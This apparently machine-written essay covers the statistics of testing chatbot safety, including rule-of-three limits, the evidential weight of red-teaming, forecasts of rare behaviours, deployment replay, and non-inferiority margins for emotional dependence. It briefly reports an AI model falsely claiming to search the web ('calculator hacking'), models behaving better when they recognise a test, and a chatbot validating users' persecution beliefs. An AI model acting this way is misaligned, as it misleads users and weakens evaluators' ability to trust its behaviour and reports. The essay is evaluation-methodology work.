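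Measurement error gets in the way of testing a very small margin when it adds a fixed amount to the result, such as the effect of being paid, because that amount does not shrink with the margin. Careless or noisy answers are not an obstacle in this way, because they shrink every effect by the same proportion and researchers can allow for the loss. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) used a six-question measure of well-being with a reliability of about 0.88. Noise of that size turns a true effect of 0.100 into about 0.094, and an effect of 0.001 into about 0.00094.

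The choice of questionnaire can matter more than either. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year without randomising them. People who used social chatbots more became lonelier according to a single question about emotional isolation, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Facebook's word counts measure feelings even less directly. Software that counts single words will treat "I'm not happy" as positive, and someone who sees gloomier posts may write gloomier ones out of politeness.

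Researchers can check for some of these errors by giving both arms of a trial the same chatbot. Any difference beyond chance must then come from the experiment itself. This check can't detect errors that the chatbot causes, for instance when users who find it upsetting stop answering the questionnaires. When a company compares two versions, it can also remove the effect of expectations by hiding from users which version they have. It can't hide from people that they have no chatbot, so the comparison between using a chatbot and not using one, which matters most for total harm, is also the most open to systematic error.

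Probably no trial comparing a chatbot with no chatbot can be trusted to measure effects much smaller than d = 0.01 on questionnaires about mood or loneliness. This is a rough guess based on the errors above. If the true limit were five times lower, it would be 0.002. By the earlier formula, an effect of 0.01 on all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would move about 2.1 million more people over the distress cutoff, and an effect of 0.002 would move about 420,000.

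## How are rare and severe harms tested against a limit?

A trial with a few thousand people will almost never include a hospital admission that a chatbot caused, so researchers test a limit on such events by searching a large number of messages for them. Often they find none. The limit here is the earlier margin of about one serious event per 10 billion messages, and an interaction is one user message plus the chatbot's reply.

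### What zero events rule out

Suppose a harmful event follows a share p of messages, and each message is independent of the others. The chance that one message is harmless is 1 − p, so the chance of n harmless messages in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Researchers who have seen no events can reject any p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p they can't reject is the upper confidence limit:

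(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a harm never occurs in n independent interactions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a 1983 medical paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* If 300 patients take a drug and none has a severe reaction, the true rate could still be 1 in 100. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded.

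The earlier margin was one event per 9.36 billion messages, so a company needs about 28 billion messages without an event to show that its chatbot's rate is within the margin. ChatGPT's users sent that many in eleven days in July 2025. No company could run a test of that size before release, so the test would have to use the public's messages after release.

A chatbot can also be within the limit and fail. If its true rate is half the limit, it will cause 1.5 events on average in those eleven days, and the chance of seeing none is only 22%. The company can plan a longer test that tolerates some events:

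| Most events allowed | Messages needed | Time at the 2025 volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 billion | 11 days |
| 1 | 44 billion | 17 days |
| 5 | 98 billion | 38 days |
| 12 | 182 billion | 71 days |

With the last plan, a chatbot at half the limit has an 82% chance of passing. But a chatbot exactly at the limit would put about 19 people in hospital while the company waited for the result. The company also has to choose a plan in advance. If it started with the first plan and moved to the next each time it learned of an admission, a chatbot at the limit would pass more than 5% of the time.

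These numbers hold only if the company learns of every event. If it hears of only one hospital admission in ten, it needs ten times as many messages, and a clean run would take about three and a half months. Companies probably hear of far fewer, since a patient who took a wrong dose has little reason to tell the maker of the chatbot.

### Testing the claim that something is absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided test for claims that a capability is absent. The researcher sets a threshold rate p₀, runs n independent trials, counts k successes, and checks whether k is low enough to reject every rate of p₀ or higher. This is a non-inferiority test for an event rate, and the rule of three covers the case where k is zero. When they applied the test to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations had too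 few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

They also propose a sequential test, in which researchers check the result as they go and stop once it is clear. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. A simplified example shows where the saving comes from. With a threshold of 1 harmful reply in 100 prompts, a fixed test that allows no harmful replies takes 299 prompts. A model whose true rate is 1 in 1,000 would fail it about a quarter of the time. Allowing one harmful reply increases the fixed test to 473 prompts.

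In the sequential version, the researchers calculate after every prompt how many times more likely the results are at a rate of 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 100. They stop when this ratio reaches 20. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the ratio would reach 20 at most 5% of the time, however often they checked, as with the e-values described earlier. With no harmful replies, the ratio reaches 20 after 332 prompts, 30% fewer than 473. With one harmful reply, it takes 587 prompts.

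A company that tests many harms may need to correct for the number of tests. If it tests 20 harms that are all exactly at their limits, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe, divides the 5% error rate by 20. The rule of three then becomes a rule of six, and the clean run takes 56 billion messages. This correction matters when a company reports whichever harms passed, but it isn't necessary for the claim that all 20 harms are below their limits, because that claim requires every test to succeed. The two one-sided tests need no correction for the same reason.

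### What a clean benchmark shows

Companies test models before release with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts, and with red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful replies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean run, one with no harmful replies, should change an estimate of a model's rate of harm. The widely used benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts. The chance of a clean run is 59% if the model gives harmful replies at a rate of 0.001, and 77% if the rate is 0.0005. The ratio of these chances is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before a clean run should afterwards put the chance of the higher rate at 44%.

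Kaur's general formula gives the number of clean prompts needed to divide the odds of the higher rate by some factor:

n ≈ ln(factor) ÷ (p × (1 − r))

Here p is the higher rate and r is the lower rate divided by p. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, dividing the odds by 10 takes 458 prompts, so AdvBench is big enough. If the higher rate is instead the limit of one event per 9.36 billion messages, and the lower rate is half that, dividing the odds by 10 takes 43 billion prompts. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run, which is enough to halve the odds only if the higher rate is at least 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur wants evaluators to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

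Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains one harmful reply. When harm is very rare, the clean run gives almost no evidence, while the single failure doubles the odds of the higher rate. When harm is common, Kaur calls the clean run the stronger evidence. But 520 prompts should produce about five harmful replies at a rate of 1 in 100 and between two and three at 1 in 200, so a single harmful reply also favors the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean run does.

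Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.001. To know the 90%, testers have to run the same campaign on a model they know is unsafe, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report this. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. The result shows whether testers can get a harmful reply out of the model, not how often ordinary users will receive one.

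Benchmark prompts also can't all be counted as independent tests, because many are variations on a template and a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

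Benchmark prompts also differ from ordinary messages. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. Finding no harmful responses on a benchmark therefore doesn't set an upper limit on harm in ordinary use, unless we assume some link between the benchmark prompts and ordinary messages. Adversarial prompts may still be close to what real attackers send, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

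The rule of three also assumes that one failed attempt doesn't help the next, but AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, may keep their progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a clean test proves about repeated attempts depends on how much progress an agent loses when it fails. For example, an attack might have two steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. An agent that returns to the start after each failure has a 0.1% chance of completing the attack in 1,000 attempts, compared with about 26% for an agent that keeps the first step once it has succeeded.

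### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test that finds no harmful replies loses information, because it counts a prompt that almost produced one the same as a prompt that never would. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will give the harmful reply if someone sends that prompt once. They can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, or estimate it by sending the same prompt many times.

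They then look at the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend the pattern to larger numbers of prompts. If p is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), lies on a straight line against ln n. In other words, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion. (The paper writes the line as ln(1/n) = aψ + b but makes a sign error in solving it, which should give ψ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a.)

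Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p above one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above ten in a million. The values of −ln p at these thresholds are 13.8 and 11.5, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by about 0.83. If this ratio holds for two more tenfold increases, −ln p falls to 8.0, and the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would produce the harmful reply about once in 3,000 tries. For the riskiest of 10 billion prompts, −ln p would be 3.2 and the probability 4%.

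The forecast depends heavily on the two measurements. If the second had been four in a million instead of ten, the forecast for 10 billion prompts would have been about 0.26%, roughly 15 times lower.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the settings in which they forecast the riskiest prompt, 72% were that close, and the average error was about fifty-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

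The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but they haven't tested this. A company would need about 10 million test prompts to forecast for 10 billion without exceeding a thousandfold increase. The method also assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones. That assumption would fail if attackers changed their approach when a model refuses, or if users found new uses for a better model.

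### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI avoids much of the difference between tests and ordinary use by taking its prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues remove the old model's last reply from each conversation and have the new model write another. A second model then checks each new reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tools or giving unsafe help with self-harm. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real replies and compare the rates. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

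The method also reduces the risk that a model behaves better because it recognises a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional evaluations.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were "roughly 10x larger". The largest error Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 is a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while claiming to search the web, but the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. They were better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are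 the ones a company most needs to know about.

According to OpenAI's post, the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, a figure that Williams and colleagues don't give. It may reflect the samples of about 200,000 conversations from each of the first three releases, in which a behaviour that rare would appear once on average and not at all 37% of the time. Williams and colleagues' threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour is 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. They assumed that their audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours with a total error rate of 5%, or 0.5% for each. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, a behaviour has to appear 20 times on average to have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times, and 20 in 700,000 is 1 in 35,000.

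The limit of one serious event per 10 billion messages is about 50,000 times lower than even the more generous figure. Williams and colleagues accept that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards.

If all the serious events came from the 0.05% of messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts, a company would need about 14 million such messages with no serious event, instead of 28 billion messages of every kind. It could generate that many replies before release, but it would first have to find the risky messages and then judge whether each reply was harmful.

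### Why most alarms are false

Companies find rare messages with classifiers, programs that flag those that seem to belong to some category. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is truly dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of dangerous messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million messages:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
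| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged messages are dangerous. If the company reported the share of messages flagged as the rate of dangerous messages, it would report 1% instead of 0.01%.

The company can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of dangerous messages caught − false alarm rate)

With the right numbers, the formula gives exactly 1 in 10,000. If the company thinks the false alarm rate is 0.9% when it is 1%, the formula gives about 12 in 10,000. If it thinks the rate is 1.1%, the result is below zero. So a small mistake about the classifier's false alarm rate can cause an error in the estimate many times larger than the rate being measured.

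OpenAI compares estimating how many users show signs of distress to testing for rare diseases. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 harmless message in 10,000 would produce that number, before any correction, even if no message showed such signs.

For the rarest harms, people have to check the flagged cases. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in a million, 28 billion messages would produce about 28,000 false alarms, while a chatbot exactly at the limit would produce about three real events. A team could read 28,000 conversations, but it might not recognise the real events, because conversations rarely show what happened to the person afterwards. If the classifier catches only half of the harmful events, a test that detects none has to be twice as long to support the same limit.

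### Users in distress, bad replies and harm

Public discussion often mixes up three rates: how many users are in distress, how often the chatbot replies badly, and how often it causes harm. OpenAI's best-known figures are about distress. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though these categories overlap. Among 1.2 billion users, 0.07% would be 840,000 people a week, but like the suicide figure it has no comparator.

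The study by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, discussed earlier, measured something closer to bad replies. The most common severe risk, that a conversation would distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and rates were higher in personal areas such as relationships. In some flagged conversations, Claude agreed that people were persecuting the user, and in others it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. About 1 in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, which is again a rate of distress.

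Sharma and colleagues call what they measured *potential*, because a transcript seldom shows what a user goes on to believe or do. Some users said they regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, but others who were harmed may never come back to report it, so these reports don't show how often harm occurs.

The paper by Williams and colleagues makes it possible to set bad replies beside distress. The figures are per 100,000 messages or replies. Those for distress are from October 2025, and those for replies are for GPT-5.4 in March 2026:

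| Subject | Messages showing signs of distress or attachment | Bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania or delusions | 10 | 5.2 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 50 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 30 | 32.1 |

Dividing one column by the other doesn't give the rate at which ChatGPT fails people in distress, because the two columns come from different classifiers, models and samples of users. For emotional reliance the result would be 107%, which is impossible if every bad reply went to a user who was already attached. ChatGPT can also encourage reliance in someone who showed no sign of it. Clinicians disagree about what counts as a bad reply, too. OpenAI reports that those who rated the same replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

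The second column can help to test a limit on harm, although neither column is a rate of harm. If 3.7 in 100,000 of all ChatGPT's replies gave unsafe help with self-harm, there would be about 35 million such replies a year at the 2025 volume. To stay within an allowance of 100 serious events a year, no more than one in 350,000 of those replies could lead to a suicide attempt or another serious injury that would not otherwise have happened. A company can measure the number of bad replies to within about a factor of two. To learn how many of them lead to serious harm, it would have to find out what happened to the users and compare them with similar people who received a better reply or never asked.

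## Who would set the margin for an AI system, and how?

The trials of chatbots on people did not set a margin for harm, but some researchers who test the models directly have started to. Software firms also set margins when they experiment on their users. An interaction is one answer to a test prompt in tests of models, and one week of use by one person in the worked example on emotional dependence below.

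### Margins in tests of AI models

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether models behave as safely when developers wrap them in extra software, such as a second copy of the model that criticises the first one's answers. He scored 60,112 answers from six models on four benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. He registered a margin of 2 percentage points in advance, the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

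Adding the critic lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points overall, well within the margin. But it lowered the score on the bias benchmark by 7.6 points and raised the score on truthfulness by 4.1, and the two changes largely cancelled out. Gringras tested three kinds of extra software on four benchmarks, and only 4 of the 12 comparisons passed when tested separately. Models can also change in opposite directions on the same benchmark. Software that splits a question into parts changed the average flattery score by only 0.2 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 got 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 got 18.8 points better.

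A margin in percentage points also means different things at different starting levels. If 98% of answers are safe, a loss of 2 points doubles the number of unsafe ones. On the flattery benchmark, where only about a third of answers avoided flattery, the same loss increases failures by about 3%.

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studies models that contain many small subnetworks and use a few of them for each word. Operators can save time by using fewer, but this raised one model's compliance with harmful requests by 18.4 points in a test where the prompt told it not to refuse. The SafeStart method uses the usual number of subnetworks for the prompt and the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) of the answer, which removes most of the increase. The researchers set the margin at 3 points after they had run the first two models.

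Potraghloo and colleagues also reran unchanged models with the prompts in a different order, and the share of harmful answers moved by up to 2.75 points. A model could therefore differ from itself by more than a 2-point margin. So 3 points is close to the smallest margin this test could support, but an operator can't infer from that how many extra harmful answers are acceptable. For a later test on 889 new requests, the researchers fixed the whole analysis before generating any answers, and SafeStart passed on two of three models.

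In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) adopted their margin even later. They altered models' internal computations to make the models more or less willing to carry out harmful requests, and compared two ways of working out the alteration. A reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the main results were in, and all five comparisons passed. They describe this margin as "neither prespecified nor independently established as practically negligible".

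The published intervals show how many comparisons would have passed with other margins:

| Margin | Gringras: passes out of 12 | Bonás and colleagues: passes out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 0 |
| 2 points | 4 | 1 |
| 3 points | 5 | 1 |
| 5 points | 6 | 4 |
| 7 points | 8 | 5 |

Margins in standard deviations raise the same problem. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed two experiments on advice to jurors. Participants read about a killing and saw conflicting advice on whether the defendant should go to prison, with one recommendation labelled as a judge's and the other as an AI's. No AI was involved; the researchers only swapped the labels. Participants then chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). Xie tested whether it mattered which of the two had recommended prison, using the conventional small effect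 of d = 0.20 as the margin.

The first experiment passed at 0.20 and would have passed at 0.15, but not at 0.10. The second was inconclusive at 0.20, with p = 0.051, and would have passed at 0.25. On the sentencing scale, 0.20 is almost half a point. Lawyers could say whether half a point matters to a defendant, and their answer would be a better basis for the margin than the convention.

### Margins in software firms' experiments

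When online firms test a change on a random share of users, they hope to improve some measures without damaging others, called guardrail metrics. *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule, which requires a change to improve at least one success metric and pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail metric.

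As with the two one-sided tests, adding guardrails doesn't require a stricter error rate, but it does require more data. A harmless change with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. With a 98% chance on each, it would pass all ten 82% of the time. An AI company that tested for ten kinds of harm with ordinary sample sizes would usually fail a safe model, and might widen the margins in response.

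Tatiana Xifara's *Designing Experimentation Guardrails* (2021) describes how Airbnb reviews and discusses an experiment if a key company measure falls by more than a preset amount. A separate check catches experiments too small for that limit to be meaningful. About 25 experiments a month triggered a review, and about four in five of them went ahead afterwards.

This works for a measure such as revenue, because the firm loses money when it makes a mistake. If the measure were users' dependence on a chatbot, mistakes would harm the users instead, and a review made up only of employees would have little reason to stop a popular change.

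### What the European code asks for

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety and security chapter must state in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify the method. For four named risks, including harmful manipulation, they must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached.

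Under the Code, companies also have to leave a "safety margin" between the estimated risk and the limit, to allow for flaws in their tests, later gains in the model's abilities and safeguards that fail. The margin in a non-inferiority test is the limit itself. A company needs both a limit and a safety margin, and the Code leaves the company to propose them.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is hard to describe that way when nobody intended it. However, signatories also have to look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health, and they may use criteria other than tiers for these. A total harm allowance could be one of those criteria.

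Developers' rules from 2025 don't set a number either. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes, only in words, a warning level for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before a release, but did not announce a score at which it would hold a model back.

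### A worked procedure for emotional dependence

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot with 1 million weekly users and releases several new versions a year. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The outcome has to be something that people without the chatbot can also report. Nobody can depend on a chatbot they don't use, so a questionnaire about missing the chatbot would make any chatbot look harmful compared with having no chatbot. So the company asks whether time spent on any app or device has led people to see less of their friends, sleep badly or miss work. Outside clinicians choose the score above which someone probably needs help, and 10% of users score above it at the start.

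A regulator allows 5,000 more people above that cutoff per year, or 1 in 200 users, compared with what would have happened without the chatbot. By the formula derived earlier, the margin for a year of use is:

5,000 ÷ (1 million × 0.1755) = 0.0285 standard deviations

The margin for one week depends on how the effect is assumed to accumulate. If nothing fades, the margin is 0.0285 ÷ 52, or about 0.00055, and a 12-week trial would have to rule out a difference of 0.0066. If a fifth of the accumulated effect fades each week, the total levels off at five times the weekly effect, so the margin for one week is 0.0057. After 12 weeks the effect would have reached 93% of its final size, so the trial would have to rule out a difference of 0.0265. The company may use this looser limit only if it has already measured the fading, for example by following heavy users after they stop.

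The company then pays half of a group of volunteers to give up AI companions for 12 weeks. Suppose 6,000 people in each half finish, their starting scores explain three-quarters of the variation in their final scores, and the two halves end up with equal average scores. The upper confidence limit is 0.015, so the chatbot passes with a margin of 0.0265 but not with 0.0066. At the rates paid in the two-week deactivation trial, participant payments would total about $4.7 million.

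### A fixed reference model

The version in that trial becomes the reference for later ones. It may already have used up 0.015 of the 0.0265, which would leave 0.0115 for all later changes together. The company tests each new version against the reference by randomly assigning users to one or the other without telling them which.

If the company compared each version only with the previous one, small losses could add up, as in biocreep. Four versions, each 0.008 worse than the last, could all pass, and the fourth would be 0.032 worse than the reference, above the limit of 0.0265.

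OpenAI's comparison of October 2025 shows why the choice of reference matters. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, automatic graders judged that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the GPT-5 it replaced. Because the old score was so poor, a new version that followed the guidelines only 49% of the time would also have passed a large enough non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points. OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare the update with an older model, GPT-4o, and they found 42% fewer undesired replies from the update. However, these scores rate replies to selected conversations, while the allowance is about what happens to people.

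The trial that compared the reference model with no chatbot becomes outdated as users and their alternatives change, so the company has to keep that model running and repeat the trial from time to time.

### A second limit for people who clearly get worse

Suppose a new version makes 1 in 100 of a system's million users a full standard deviation more dependent and doesn't affect anyone else. The average rises by 0.01 standard deviations, which is within the margin of 0.0115, although 10,000 people are much worse off.

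So the company also counts users whose score rises by at least 0.8 standard deviations over the 12 weeks. With the reference version, perhaps 5% of users get that much worse for unrelated reasons. The regulator sets a separate limit of 5,000 additional such users, or half a percentage point. In the example, about 6 in 10 of the affected users, roughly 6,000 people, would be newly counted as clearly worse, so the true effect would exceed this limit.

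Each of the two tests needs about 23,500 people per group to give a new version that is no different from the reference an 80% chance of passing. The version must pass both, so if the tests were independent, a harmless version would pass only 64% of the time. Raising the chance to 90% on each test takes about 32,500 people per group, or 65,000 of the company's million users.

The company also needs nearly equal response rates, because the error of 0.005 from a one-point gap in dropout, worked out earlier, would be almost half of this margin.

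A count of people who get worse can also miss something, because a net change of zero may hide some people getting worse while others improve. Potraghloo and colleagues found a similar pattern in model answers. On plain harmful requests, using fewer subnetworks left one model's share of harmful answers unchanged, but 28 verdicts flipped, compared with 9 when they reran the original model. A company could check for this by also comparing how many users clearly improve in each group.

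### What happens after the test

The regulator writes down the consequences before the trial starts:

| Result against the reference | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Both upper limits are below their margins | The company may release the version to everyone |
| Either interval includes its margin | The company may release it to a limited share of users |
| Either interval lies wholly above its margin | The company does not release it |

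If the result is inconclusive, the company can use the allowance to set the share of users who get the new version. If the upper limit for the average effect is 0.020 and the margin is 0.0115, the company may give the new version to 0.0115 ÷ 0.020, or about 57%, of its users and keep the rest on the reference version. The total harm then stays within the allowance even if the true effect is as large as the upper limit. The company can collect more data, using a method that allows for repeated looks at the data, and widen the release if the upper limit falls.

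If the reference version does worse than no chatbot by more than the margin, the company has no safe version to return to and would have to change the product, for instance by limiting very long sessions or making it less affectionate. It should also stop taking new users until the changed version passes.

If the chatbot grows to 2 million users, the yearly margin halves and the reference no longer passes. The reference's upper limit of 0.015 stays within the margin only up to about 1.8 million users, and at that size there is no room for later versions to be worse. If trials comparing the chatbot with no chatbot can't be trusted below about 0.01, the method stops working at roughly 2.7 million users.

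Larger companies would have to rely more on replaying real conversations and on follow-up studies of users who received bad replies. Alternatively, the regulator could let the allowance grow with the number of users, but that is a decision about how much harm to accept and should be made deliberately.

New kinds of users also call for a new test. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited models that choose among options and report how confident they are. One model was calibrated on English to be right 95% of the time on the cases it decided alone, but it met that target in only 8 of 51 other combinations of language and region. A limit on dependence that a company has tested on English-speaking adults may fail as badly for teenagers or in another country.

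### Who should decide

In the model tests above, the researchers chose the margin themselves or adopted one a reviewer suggested. That is fine for research, where readers can apply a stricter margin to the published interval. A company that tests its own product has a direct interest in the result. But it also has the best data and knows the most about what its chatbot does, so a regulator can't set the margin without its help.

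Users have a good claim to set the margin, since they take the risk. An adult who knows that 1 user in 200 may become seriously dependent could reasonably accept those odds. But dependence weakens the judgement needed for that choice, and users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to Claude conversations that risked distorting their views. Families also bear some of the harm, and they never agreed to the risk.

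It would probably be best for a regulator to set the total allowance after hearing from users and clinicians, and for the company to derive the margin from it in public before the trial. The FDA similarly set the limit in its rule for diabetes drugs after consulting outside experts. Setting the allowance is a judgement about values and doesn't require access to the company's systems. Deriving the margin is mostly arithmetic and measurement, which outsiders can check.

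### Who has to prove what

Under an ordinary significance test, the company may carry on unless someone shows harm, whereas a non-inferiority test requires the company to show that any harm is smaller than the margin. When the evidence is weak, the result depends almost entirely on which test is used. In a 12-week trial with 100 people per group, a margin of 0.0265 and the same adjustment for starting scores, a significance test would miss a chatbot that did twice the acceptable harm about 88% of the time. A harmless chatbot would pass the non-inferiority test only about 10% of the time.

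Requiring the company to prove that any harm is below the margin gives it a reason to run a large trial, whereas requiring others to prove harm rewards a small one. The objection is that no trial is large enough when the margin is very small, so the requirement amounts to a ban. It could also keep a helpful product from lonely people who have few alternatives, and small firms can't spend $4.7 million on each trial. These are good reasons to scale the burden with the number of users, so that a firm with 20,000 users might only have to report complaints and rule out large effects. They are weaker reasons for letting a firm with a billion users treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

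A company should derive its margin from the allowance, not pick one because its trial can meet it. If the largest trial it can afford rules out only harms above 0.05, it can honestly report that. But it should publish the 0.05 next to the derived margin, and call the harm negligible only if 0.05 is at or below that margin. If it reports only the number its trial can meet, readers can't tell whether that number was set by a strict limit on harm or by the trial's budget.

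### Weighing the costs instead

Some would weigh benefits against harms instead of fixing a margin in advance. Suppose a new version is worth 3 dollars a year to each user, and society values avoiding one more person above the dependence cutoff at 5,000 dollars. An effect of d raises the share of users above the cutoff by about 0.1755 × d, which costs 0.1755 × d × 5,000 dollars per user. The version is then worth releasing if d is below about 0.0034. This break-even point is also a margin, but it doesn't shrink as the company grows, because total benefits and harms both grow in proportion to the number of users.

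Error rates can also be based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Someone who thinks that releasing a harmful version is 19 times as bad as holding back a harmless one should release only if the probability that it is harmful is below 5%. With a ratio of 4 to 1, the threshold is 20%. The usual 5% therefore implies that one mistake is much worse than the other, an assumption that few people who use it have examined.

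The difficulty is that the result depends on the prices chosen. If avoiding one case of dependence were worth 50,000 dollars instead of 5,000, the break-even point would fall to 0.00034, and a company could argue for any value in between. The calculation also lets small gains for a million people outweigh serious harm to a few thousand others, which many philosophers reject. Comparing costs is still a sensible way to argue about the allowance before the trial. A company that does so after the trial can adjust the prices until its product passes, just as it could have adjusted a margin.
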